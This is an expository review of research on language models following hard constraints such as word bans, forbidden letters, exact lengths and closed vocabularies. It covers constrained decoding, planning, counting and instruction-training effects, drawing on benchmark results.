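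In Kutomanov's own test, the text doesn't have to make sense. The model receives a text of random short nouns and a set of replacement rules, and has to copy the text while applying the rules. In one example, the rules are "james -> hang" and "reign -> steal", and the text begins "reign cab reign luck cab luck". The correct answer begins "steal cab steal luck cab luck". A program checks each replacement separately.

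This task is closer to a closed vocabulary than IFScale is, because its rules apply wherever a listed word appears. It is easier than a closed vocabulary in one respect, since the prompt supplies the substitutes that a writer would otherwise have to find.

GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 word-replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. In about a third of its answers, the model skipped lines, merged lines or stopped early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of these errors by about 11. For a given length and share of words to replace, the number of rules did not affect those odds.

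Kutomanov suggests that the model finds its place by matching the last few words it wrote with the same words in the original. Each replacement breaks the match, because the new word isn't in the original. This would explain why the model lost its place more often when it had to replace more words, but the experiment doesn't test the mechanism directly.

In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) then extended the test to seven models and distinguished between a model losing its place and making a wrong replacement. The follow-up also accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The table shows the number of rules and, separately, the answer length at which each model makes only half of the replacements correctly.

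| Model | Rules | Length of answer, in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 18,000 (extrapolated) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34 | 842 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24 | 170,000 (extrapolated) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19 | 4,524 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17 | 39,459 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15 | 932 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10 | 197 |

GPT-4o mini's limit is still about 37 rules, but the new figure is for 50% accuracy and the old one was for 95%, so the revised estimate is much less favourable than it looks. The models also rank differently on the two limits, so coping with many rules and applying them over a long text seem to be partly separate abilities. Most of the seven models are small and cheap, and the results can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 5,000 required words.

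Models also replaced words that no rule covered. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the first set of GPT-4o mini's answers and found that the model often did this, nearly always using a replacement word from one of the rules. In 66% of the answers with such changes, the model had made every required replacement correctly, so the original scoring counted these answers as perfect. Sarkar could check only the 38% of answers that kept the right number of words in each line. In the follow-up, all seven models made such changes more often as the share of words to replace increased.

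### Where forbidden letters slip in

Vasileva's letter rule reads "Your response must not contain the letter [X] anywhere. No exceptions." The banned letters were between the fifth and fifteenth most common in English. The 15 models she tested broke the rule 5,267 times, but not always while trying to follow it. In 989 cases the model refused and used the letter in its explanation, and in another 210 it used the letter when restating the rule. About nine in ten of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals, while the Llama models never refused.

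That leaves 4,022 genuine failures, apart from a few caused by capital letters. In 70.6% of these, the violation came in the first fifth of the response. Vasileva concludes that a model either uses the forbidden letter almost at once or avoids it altogether.

A simple calculation supports this. If every response had the same chance of a slip at each word, and half of the responses got through without one, only 26% of the failed responses would have their first slip in the first fifth of the text. The actual share is much higher, so the risk must vary a lot between responses, with some almost safe and others likely to fail within a few words. Some of this variation is between models. GPT-5.5 broke the rule 58 times, including refusals, while Llama 3.1 405B broke it 511 times. If models tended to become more likely to break the rule as they wrote, first slips would come later.

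The slips may come later than the figure shows. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced 24% of the genuine failures, and their first slips typically came within the first 3% of the text. These two models often left out the answer tags, so some of those early slips may have been in their reasoning. The other models' first slips typically came later, such as about 12% of the way through for the Llama models.

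### What a ban does to the answer

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested eight restrictions on seven models trained to follow instructions, including bans on commas, bullet points, the word "the", and linking words such as "however" and "therefore". The models followed most of the restrictions more than 90% of the time, but these pass rates don't measure how good the answers were.

However, the answers became much less thorough. Model judges compared each answer with the same model's unrestricted answer and rated how fully each covered the subject. The average loss ranged from 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A ban on commas shortened one of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 685 tokens to 297.

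Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so the researchers also checked how much information was missing. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unrestricted answers and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted ones. With a ban on bullet points, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims.

Banning "however" and similar words lowered thoroughness by 14% to 32% in the three models the researchers studied most closely. This is surprising because the ban is among the easiest rules to follow, and a model can usually leave out "however" without changing the rest of the sentence.

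#### Writing first and applying the ban later

The models could write fuller answers under the same rules. In a test with ten questions and two bans, one on commas and one on "the", the researchers had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to obey the ban. The table shows the length of the rewritten answer as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

| Model | Ban applied from the start | Ban applied in a rewrite |
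|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the loss a planning failure, in which the model settles on a short answer when it reads the ban, although it could write a long one. Linear probes support this explanation, as they could predict much of the variation in answer length from only the activations at the end of the prompt (R² between 0.51 and 0.94).

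The rewriting test is less conclusive than it seems, because only the rewriting prompt explicitly asked the model to stay comprehensive, and that request could account for some of the recovery. The table also measures length rather than content.

#### Before and after instruction training

The researchers then tested base models, the versions not yet trained to follow instructions. They used GPT-4o to judge the change in thoroughness for both versions.

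| Ban | Llama: trained | Llama: base | Qwen: trained | Qwen: base | Mistral: trained | Mistral: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −31% | −18% | −71% | −2% | −24% | −8% |
| "The" | −24% | −23% | −51% | +5% | −20% | −24% |
| Linking words | −23% | −3% | −37% | −6% | −16% | +1% |
| Bullet points | −17% | +12% | −18% | +16% | −3% | −6% |
| All eight restrictions | −26% | −8% | −48% | +7% | −17% | −11% |

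The base models showed no consistent loss across the eight restrictions. The researchers conclude that instruction training teaches a narrow set of templates for good answers, and that a model gives a minimal answer when a ban rules out its usual template.

This explanation fits Qwen best. For Llama and Mistral, a ban on "the" did about as much damage before instruction training as after it, so the training can't be the main cause there. Avoiding "the" may make English hard to write. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the trained models.

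Style requests also made answers less thorough. Asking for a professional tone reduced thoroughness by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. Telling Qwen to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" reduced it by 40%, although that rule applies only to the first few words. So a model may follow a style request almost every time and still write a poorer answer because of it.

### Em dashes: a habit of style as a ban

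ChatGPT's frequent em dashes became a well-known sign of machine-written text, and users complained that telling it to stop using them didn't work. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey a ban on em dashes in a user's custom instructions, which apply to all of that user's conversations. He called this a "small-but-happy win" and wrote that "it finally does what it's supposed to do". OpenAI confirmed the change in a post on Threads, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*.

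The announcement gave no success rate, and Digital Trends cautioned that a ban typed into an ordinary prompt might still fail. The announcement is good evidence that the problem existed, but weaker evidence of how well OpenAI solved it.

An em dash ban is a hard constraint, and a program can check it by looking for one character. ChatGPT probably had difficulty with the ban because it would otherwise have used em dashes so often. But the frequency of a word or character can't be the only thing that makes a ban difficult to follow, because GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), and commas are much more common than em dashes. Part of the difference may be that a benchmark places the ban next to a single task, while a custom instruction has to hold over many conversations about other things.

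### Closed word lists and plain English

Researchers have published much less on closed word lists than on bans and required words, so most of the evidence is indirect. Vasileva's closest test limited every word to a certain range of lengths, for example one to eight letters. Like a closed list, this rule applies to every word and excludes a large part of the dictionary. Models passed it 82% of the time when it was the only constraint. A list of 1,000 words would also exclude many short words, so it would probably be harder to follow.

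A request for plain English is related, and a text can meet it partially. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked for plain language, thoroughness fell by 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and 50% for Qwen2.5 7B, the largest losses among their four realistic requests. They warn that this result is partly confounded, unlike those for the other three requests. A plain-language explanation may also have to leave out technical detail that a judge would reward.

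A model limited to a closed list of words would have to reword ideas as well as leave out detail. To explain tides without "gravity", "orbit" or "tide", it would need to describe each idea in other words and avoid descriptions that need a forbidden word later. A model that writes one token at a time can easily start a sentence that it can't finish well with the permitted words.

### Blocking words as the model writes

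Software can enforce a word list exactly through constrained decoding, which changes how the next token is chosen and leaves the prompt, activations and weights alone. It repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens the rule permits at this point and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
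4. It picks one of the permitted tokens and adds it to the text.

In symbols, with p for the model's original probabilities:

new p(token) = p(token) ÷ (total p of all permitted tokens), if the rule permits the token

new p(token) = 0, otherwise

Since a word can take several tokens, the software also has to keep track of unfinished words. If the list contains "water" but not "watermelon", the software must allow the token "water" and then block "melon". Blocking tokens this way guarantees that a forbidden word never appears, which no prompt, steering vector or adapter can do.

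#### Why the text gets worse

One method blocks tokens that would immediately break the rule but doesn't check what text the permitted ones lead to. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this method as short-sighted.

Suppose a model has written "The moon" and has two likely next words, both on the list. It gives "has" a probability of 60% and "pulls" 40%. After "has", it would write "gravity" 95% of the time and "power" 5%. After "pulls", it would write "water" 90% of the time and "seawater" 10%. Of these last four words, only "power" and "water" are on the list.

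Without any blocking, the model would write "The moon has power" 3% of the time (0.6 × 0.05) and "The moon pulls water" 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). If it wrote many sentences and we kept only those that used listed words, about 92% of them would be "The moon pulls water". Under constrained decoding, the model still writes "has" 60% of the time, because that word is on the list, and can then only continue with "power". "The moon has power" therefore makes up 60% of the outputs instead of 8%.

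Better methods try to choose among complete texts that obey the rule, in proportion to their original probabilities:

new p(text) ∝ p(text), if the whole text obeys the rule

Doing this exactly would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate it, for instance by generating many candidates and giving more weight to the promising ones.

The rule also needs to be in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues blocked tokens without mentioning the format in the prompt, the text was incoherent, so they left that combination out of their experiment. Blocking a list of words without mentioning it in the prompt would probably cause the same problem, since the model would keep starting sentences that depend on blocked words.

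### The cost of the prompt and the cost of blocking

If constrained decoding distorts text, it seems the likely cause when answers in a fixed format are worse than free ones. Lee and colleagues tested this with ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX), and tasks in maths, science, logic and writing. They compared free answers, answers to a prompt that asked for the format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding added.

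In the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of these the effect was already there with the prompt alone. Examples and detailed descriptions of the format didn't remove most of the loss.

Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. With the prompt alone, GPT-5.4 nano did 2.5 points better than its free answers, but it did 15.9 points worse with constrained decoding, which blocks tokens, so the decoder caused the whole loss. Most of that loss came from formats other than JSON.

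These results don't show how much a closed word list would degrade the output. JSON fixes the brackets, quotation marks and labels but leaves the wording inside them mostly free, while a list of 1,000 words affects the wording of almost every sentence. The decoder would have to block likely tokens much more often, so it would probably cause a larger share of the damage.

The most effective remedy was again to let the model write first and apply the rule afterwards. When models had to write directly in LaTeX, a judge's score for writing quality fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 13.7 for Qwen3-8B. When they wrote freely and then converted the text, it fell by 0.5 and 6.1 points. However, fitting a finished text to a closed vocabulary means rewriting most of its sentences, whereas converting it to LaTeX can leave them unchanged.

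Constrained decoding requires control over how the software picks each token, so many users couldn't apply it to a word list. The commercial models in the study from companies other than OpenAI offered it only for JSON.

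## Explanations for the difference, tested

Constrained decoding can force a model to keep to a word list, but it doesn't explain why the model breaks the list otherwise. The results so far suggest several reasons why models follow some requests better than others. An instruction may act as a constant push on word choice, which is enough for style but not for an exact count. A small chance of error at each word may add up, so that almost every long text contains a mistake. Models may fail to plan ahead or to keep track of what they have written. Their training text may contain many named styles but few stated word counts. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each may account for failures on some constraints better than on others.

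### A constant push suits averages

This argument has three premises:

1. An instruction or a steering vector makes some tokens more likely, by about the same amount throughout the text.
2. Style depends on the average of many word choices, so a constant push can control it.
3. An exact length depends on the text ending at one particular word, which a constant push can't arrange.

The push is easiest to measure in log-odds, where p is the probability of an event:

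log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose each word of a text has a 20% chance of being formal, which is a log-odds of −1.39. Adding 1.5 raises the log-odds to 0.11, a probability of about 53%. If the choices are independent, the share of formal words in a 200-word text has a standard deviation of √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. About two-thirds of such texts would contain between 49% and 56% formal words, and nearly all would be far more formal than before.

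Now suppose that a text has a constant 1% chance of ending after each word. Its average length is 100 words, but the chance of exactly 100 is

0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037

or 0.37%. Only about 8% of texts would have between 90 and 110 words, and the likeliest single length would be one word. A push of 0.7 towards ending would halve the average to about 50 words, so a constant push can control average length as smoothly as formality. The individual texts would still vary just as widely relative to that average.

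There is good evidence for the first premise in one narrow case. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They also put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. With m for the steering strength, N for the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α for constants fitted to the data, they modelled the result as

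log-odds of the persona's answer = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The formula predicted average behaviour at steering strengths not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. In it, steering adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains, and the examples add their own amount. Prompting and steering therefore act in much the same way on a trait like this.

The pattern did not hold when the steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. One-word answers also can't show whether the effect of steering stays constant over a whole text.

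The first premise is wrong for length requests in a prompt. If models had a constant chance of stopping after each word, they would hit targets of 5, 8, 10 and 12 words about 5% of the time on average, even with that chance set to the best value for each target. The eleven models in Zhan and colleagues' main results hit them 49.5% of the time, so the request must make stopping more likely as the answer approaches the target.

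A constant steering vector could do this too, because later layers can combine it with information about position. Suppose that the log-odds of ending after word t are t − 100. The text almost never ends before word 95, has a 50% chance of ending at word 100 if it gets that far, and has exactly 100 words about 30% of the time. Adding 20 to the log-odds at every word changes them to t − 80, and the text then has exactly 80 words about 30% of the time.

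Real models have some of the counting ability that setting an exact length requires. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a count of characters to decide when to break a line, and Stolfo and colleagues' steering vectors for exact numbers of sentences usually improved compliance with a written request. Whether steering can set an exact length therefore depends on whether the model has an accurate count for the vector to act on. Some hard constraints, such as all-lowercase text, suit a constant steering vector even without a count because they need the same adjustment at every word.

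### Small errors compound

A single slip breaks a hard constraint but hardly affects a style, and, as with the word list, small risks multiply over a text. With an independent 1% risk per word, the chance of a clean 200-word text is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Only 13% of texts pass, although 99% of the words comply. A judge of formality would probably accept two informal words in 200, so part of this explanation, like the measurement objection, is about scoring.

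A constant push against forbidden words can reduce the risk, but it has to be strong to keep nearly all texts clean. A push of 1.5 would lower the risk from 1% to 0.22% per word and raise the share of clean texts to 64%. Making 95% of texts clean would take a push of about 3.7.

The calculation assumes that every word in every text has the same independent risk of a slip. If half of the texts had no risk and the other half had a 2% risk per word, the average would still be 1%, but 51% of texts would have no slips. The early slips in Vasileva's forbidden-letter test suggest this kind of variation.

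Retrying the same prompt can show whether chance explains the failures. If attempts were independent, a 13% chance of success on each attempt would give about a 50% chance of at least one success in five. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met all the constraints. The table shows the gain in success rate in percentage points.

| Model | Gain expected from independent attempts | Largest gain observed |
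|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 22 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 54 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 | 24 |

The five attempts were almost always different texts, but the models tended to repeat the same failure. Vasileva concludes that whether a model fails a particular prompt is largely determined in advance. This is compatible with her finding that different constraints within a response fail almost independently. A model might fail the paragraph count on one prompt every time without being more likely to use a forbidden word in those responses.

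Compounding also explains little about why models miss exact totals. When a text is the wrong length, the error isn't at any particular word, and a model that writes too much in one paragraph can write less in the next. The explanation fits better when a rule restricts almost every word or a response has to meet many separate constraints.

### Planning ahead and keeping count

Some constraints require a model to keep a running count or do something later in the text. According to the tracking explanation, models break these constraints because they don't keep accurate track of the information while writing about something else, or don't act on it at the right point.

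Suppose a model's internal word count picks up a small random error at each word, with a standard deviation of 0.3 words. If the errors are independent, the total error after n words has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √n, which is about 0.95 after 10 words and 3 after 100. The model would then stop at exactly the right word about 40% of the time for a 10-word target and 13% for a 100-word one.

This explanation fits short answers fairly well. The average error at 10 words would be about 0.8 words, and Zhan and colleagues measured 0.7. But it doesn't fit long texts, where the error would be only 2% or 3%. When Xie and Lee asked GPT-4.1 for passages of 1 to 1,000 words, it missed the target by 24% on average. An error that large looks more like a rough guess at the length than a count with occasional mistakes.

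Xie and Lee's written countdown also worked for models other than GPT-4.1. In free text, it raised exact length matches from about 1% to 78% for GPT-4o, 87% for DeepSeek-V3 and 83% for Qwen3-32B, though GPT-4.1 nano stayed at 46%. *Plan-and-Write* (2025), which also prompts models to count words as they write, argues that counting turns an abstract demand into a procedure with visible progress.

Xie and Lee give a theoretical reason for the improvement. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation for each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there at the next token. The fixed number of layers may explain why models can't count indefinitely, but it doesn't explain why they often miss a target of eight words.

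#### Planning and revising

If models failed mainly because they started writing without a plan, asking for one should help. Vasileva told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing, and compared the results with a control prompt that had the same output limit but didn't ask for a plan. With k constraints, the average pass rate for each constraint was close to

93.0% × 0.948ᵏ⁻¹ without the plan

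90.2% × 0.952ᵏ⁻¹ with the plan

With eight constraints, both formulas give 64%. Two of the models always produced the requested plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so failure to follow the planning instruction doesn't explain the result. A larger output limit helped DeepSeek much more. Even without a plan, the number of constraints it could meet together more than half the time rose from two to four.

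Vasileva also gave the same three models their own responses to check and revise. The share of responses that met every constraint didn't change for Claude but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek. The comparison is approximate because some revisions failed to generate.

These tests are stronger evidence against poor planning as the explanation than against poor tracking. A plan can divide an essay into three paragraphs without helping the model detect when it has written 50 words. Revision also requires the model to find its own errors, whereas in the earlier experiments where revision made length much more accurate, a program gave the model the size of its error.

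### What built-in thinking changes

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning before the answer, keeping each model's weights and the task prompts the same. The 541 prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of instruction that a program can check.

Thinking lowered the overall pass rate for all five models by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Between 10% and 20% of prompts changed result, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Senthil Kumar sorted the instruction types into three groups by how thinking affected them and what they seemed to require, then applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. The table shows the change in pass rate with thinking on, in percentage points.

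| Type of instruction | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers within 20% of the same length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and coordination, such as word limits and letter frequencies | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Exact local form, such as all capitals, no commas or a fixed final phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| No consistent effect, such as forbidden words or numbers of sentences | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

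The Qwen3 results can't confirm the grouping, because the grouping is partly based on them. The Hunyuan results are better evidence, and the first two groups moved in the expected direction in all four models.

The improvement in counting only partly supports the tracking explanation. IFEval's word-count instructions set limits such as "at least 300 words", not exact totals. There was no consistent effect for instructions on the number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points, although these also require a running count.

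The losses on exact local form fit the compounding explanation better. Thinking made the final answers longer on average, so there were more chances for a stray comma or lowercase letter. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, most of the loss disappeared. That comparison excludes more than half of the data, including the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much of the loss came from length.

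Reasoning about a rule didn't guarantee that the model followed it. Senthil Kumar used a separate model to score how relevant the reasoning was to each instruction. For counting and coordination instructions, these scores had almost no correlation with success (0.02).

In another test, Senthil Kumar took cases where a model passed in one mode and failed in the other, and swapped the failing mode's prompt activations for the passing mode's, one component at a time, before the model wrote anything. In 52% of the failures on exact local form, at least one swap led the model to pass, compared with only 31% of those on counting and coordination. The benefit of thinking for counting therefore seems to depend more on the reasoning itself, whereas the model's state at the end of the prompt often determines whether it follows a local rule. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups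 contained different kinds of failure.

### Instructions that apply at the end

A model doesn't have to count to finish with a particular phrase, but it has to act on the instruction long after reading it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) compares this to prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. Three models received an IFEval prompt, such as a request for an article in capital letters, either alone or followed by another task. The extra task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one or more maths problems, or an article to summarise.

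Overall compliance fell by up to 21 percentage points when models were also given another task. The table shows the change for several instructions when the extra task was one maths problem.

| Instruction | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Write a set number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
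| Write in capitals | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Keep to a word limit | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid given words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal suggests that models keep following bans because they can apply them at every token, while a required final phrase is easily left out because it comes much later. The results for the capitals rule don't fit this explanation well, since that rule also applies at every token. Each type of rule also had only six prompts, so a 17-point drop can come from one prompt that failed in all three runs.

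The success of the bans is evidence against a uniform risk of error per word. Responses with the extra maths problem averaged about 620 tokens. To keep commas out of 95% of texts that long, a model would need an average risk of at most about one in 12,000 per token.

Mittal's examples also suggest that many of the failures weren't caused by the model forgetting the instruction. In one, o4-mini had to write a rap that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then summarise an article. It ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. In another, it listed three dog names as bullet points, as requested, then used four more bullet points to solve a maths problem, so the checker counted seven.

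Mittal read 187 responses in which a model did the extra task correctly but broke a formatting rule that it had followed without that task. Going by Mittal's category descriptions, in about 90% of these responses the model followed the rule in one part but not throughout. The model may have taken the rule to apply only to the first task, which is a reasonable reading of some of these prompts.

Stating the formatting rule first and adding a reminder at the end raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. But those prompts also dropped the original writing task, leaving only the formatting rule and the added question. With a trivia question, responses averaged 248 tokens instead of 558. The reminder, the shorter responses, and the lack of a second task to confuse the model may all have raised compliance.

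Mittal proposes that the added task competes with the formatting rule for influence over the model's activations. If so, adding more maths problems should lower compliance with the rule further, but compliance didn't fall steadily. For o4-mini, it was 84% with one problem, 71% with three and 82% with five.

Models don't always follow bans reliably, either. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving a model a persona lowered compliance most for keywords, forbidden words, length limits and fixed endings. The paper suggests that the persona's expertise and explanatory style compete with the explicit rules. If a persona raised the log-odds of a banned technical word by 1.5, a 1% chance of using it would become about 4%. A ban may be easy to follow mainly when nothing else in the prompt makes the banned word more likely.

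### Whether training text explains the gap

Models may also have trained on more examples of style. Text on the internet often follows a description of its style, such as "a formal letter of complaint", but probably follows a statement of its exact word count much less often. The best test would be to count both kinds of example in pretraining data, but no such count seems to have been published.

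The available counts cover later training data and prompts. In *RECAST* (2025), a dataset for teaching models to follow many constraints at once, style is the most common constraint that needs a model to judge it, and length is the most common that a program can check. Length requests are therefore not rare in at least one training set. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts that developers put in software, found that a third of the instructions were constraints, but it grouped style, format and other restrictions together.

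Training experiments provide better evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with rewards from verifiers, leaving out a different category of constraint in each run. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format barely affected it. This suggests that models need specific practice with length and keywords, though the size of the drop also depends on how many test questions each category has.

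In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), researchers asked Google's Gemma for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words, and its responses never fell within the requested range. They then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in the instruction, using examples of responses that did and didn't fit the range. With the new word, many more responses fit. Gemma could evidently write at those lengths, but the ordinary wording didn't get it to do so.

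The effect of wording on exact counts also suggests that familiarity matters. In Zhan and colleagues' test with nine models, lengthening the plain request to "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly 8 words" lowered the share of answers with the exact count from 55% to 48%. Five wordings that told eleven models to avoid or exclude other lengths, such as "Use no word count except 8", lowered compliance by 12 to 31 percentage points. With one of these wordings, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. The less successful wordings are probably rarer in training text, but the researchers didn't measure how common they were, and the wordings also differ in length and structure.

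A shortage of examples can't fully explain why models miss exact counts. Samuel and colleagues trained on texts with stated lengths, which brought answers much closer to their targets but rarely to the exact number. Xie and Lee greatly improved accuracy without any training by using a countdown, with a number before every word, although text in that format must be very rare. Practice seems to teach a model roughly how much to write, but hitting an exact total also requires a reliable count.

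### Which explanation fits which constraint

| Constraint | Best explanation of the result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Write formally | A constant push changes the average word choice | The direct test of the push used one-word answers |
| Write under 100 words | A push towards brevity is enough | Other instructions can use up the space |
| Write exactly 100 words | The model lacks an accurate count or doesn't act on it | Rewording the request changes the result even for short answers |
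| Never use "however" | The word has few chances to appear | A topic or persona can make a banned word more likely |
| Avoid a common letter | Slips compound over many words | The risk varies widely between responses |
| Use only the 1,000 commonest words | Slips compound, and sentences need planning | There is little direct evidence |
| End with a given phrase | The model applies the rule to only part of the response | The tests were small and the prompts ambiguous |
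| Meet many constraints at once | Separate failures multiply | Repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way |

The tracking explanation has the strongest support for exact lengths, because a visible count improves accuracy without changing the model's weights. For the 1,000-word list, the position of the errors could help separate compounding from poor planning. If slips compound, they should be spread over all the places where the list excludes the usual word. If models start sentences they can't finish with the permitted words, more slips should come towards the ends of sentences.
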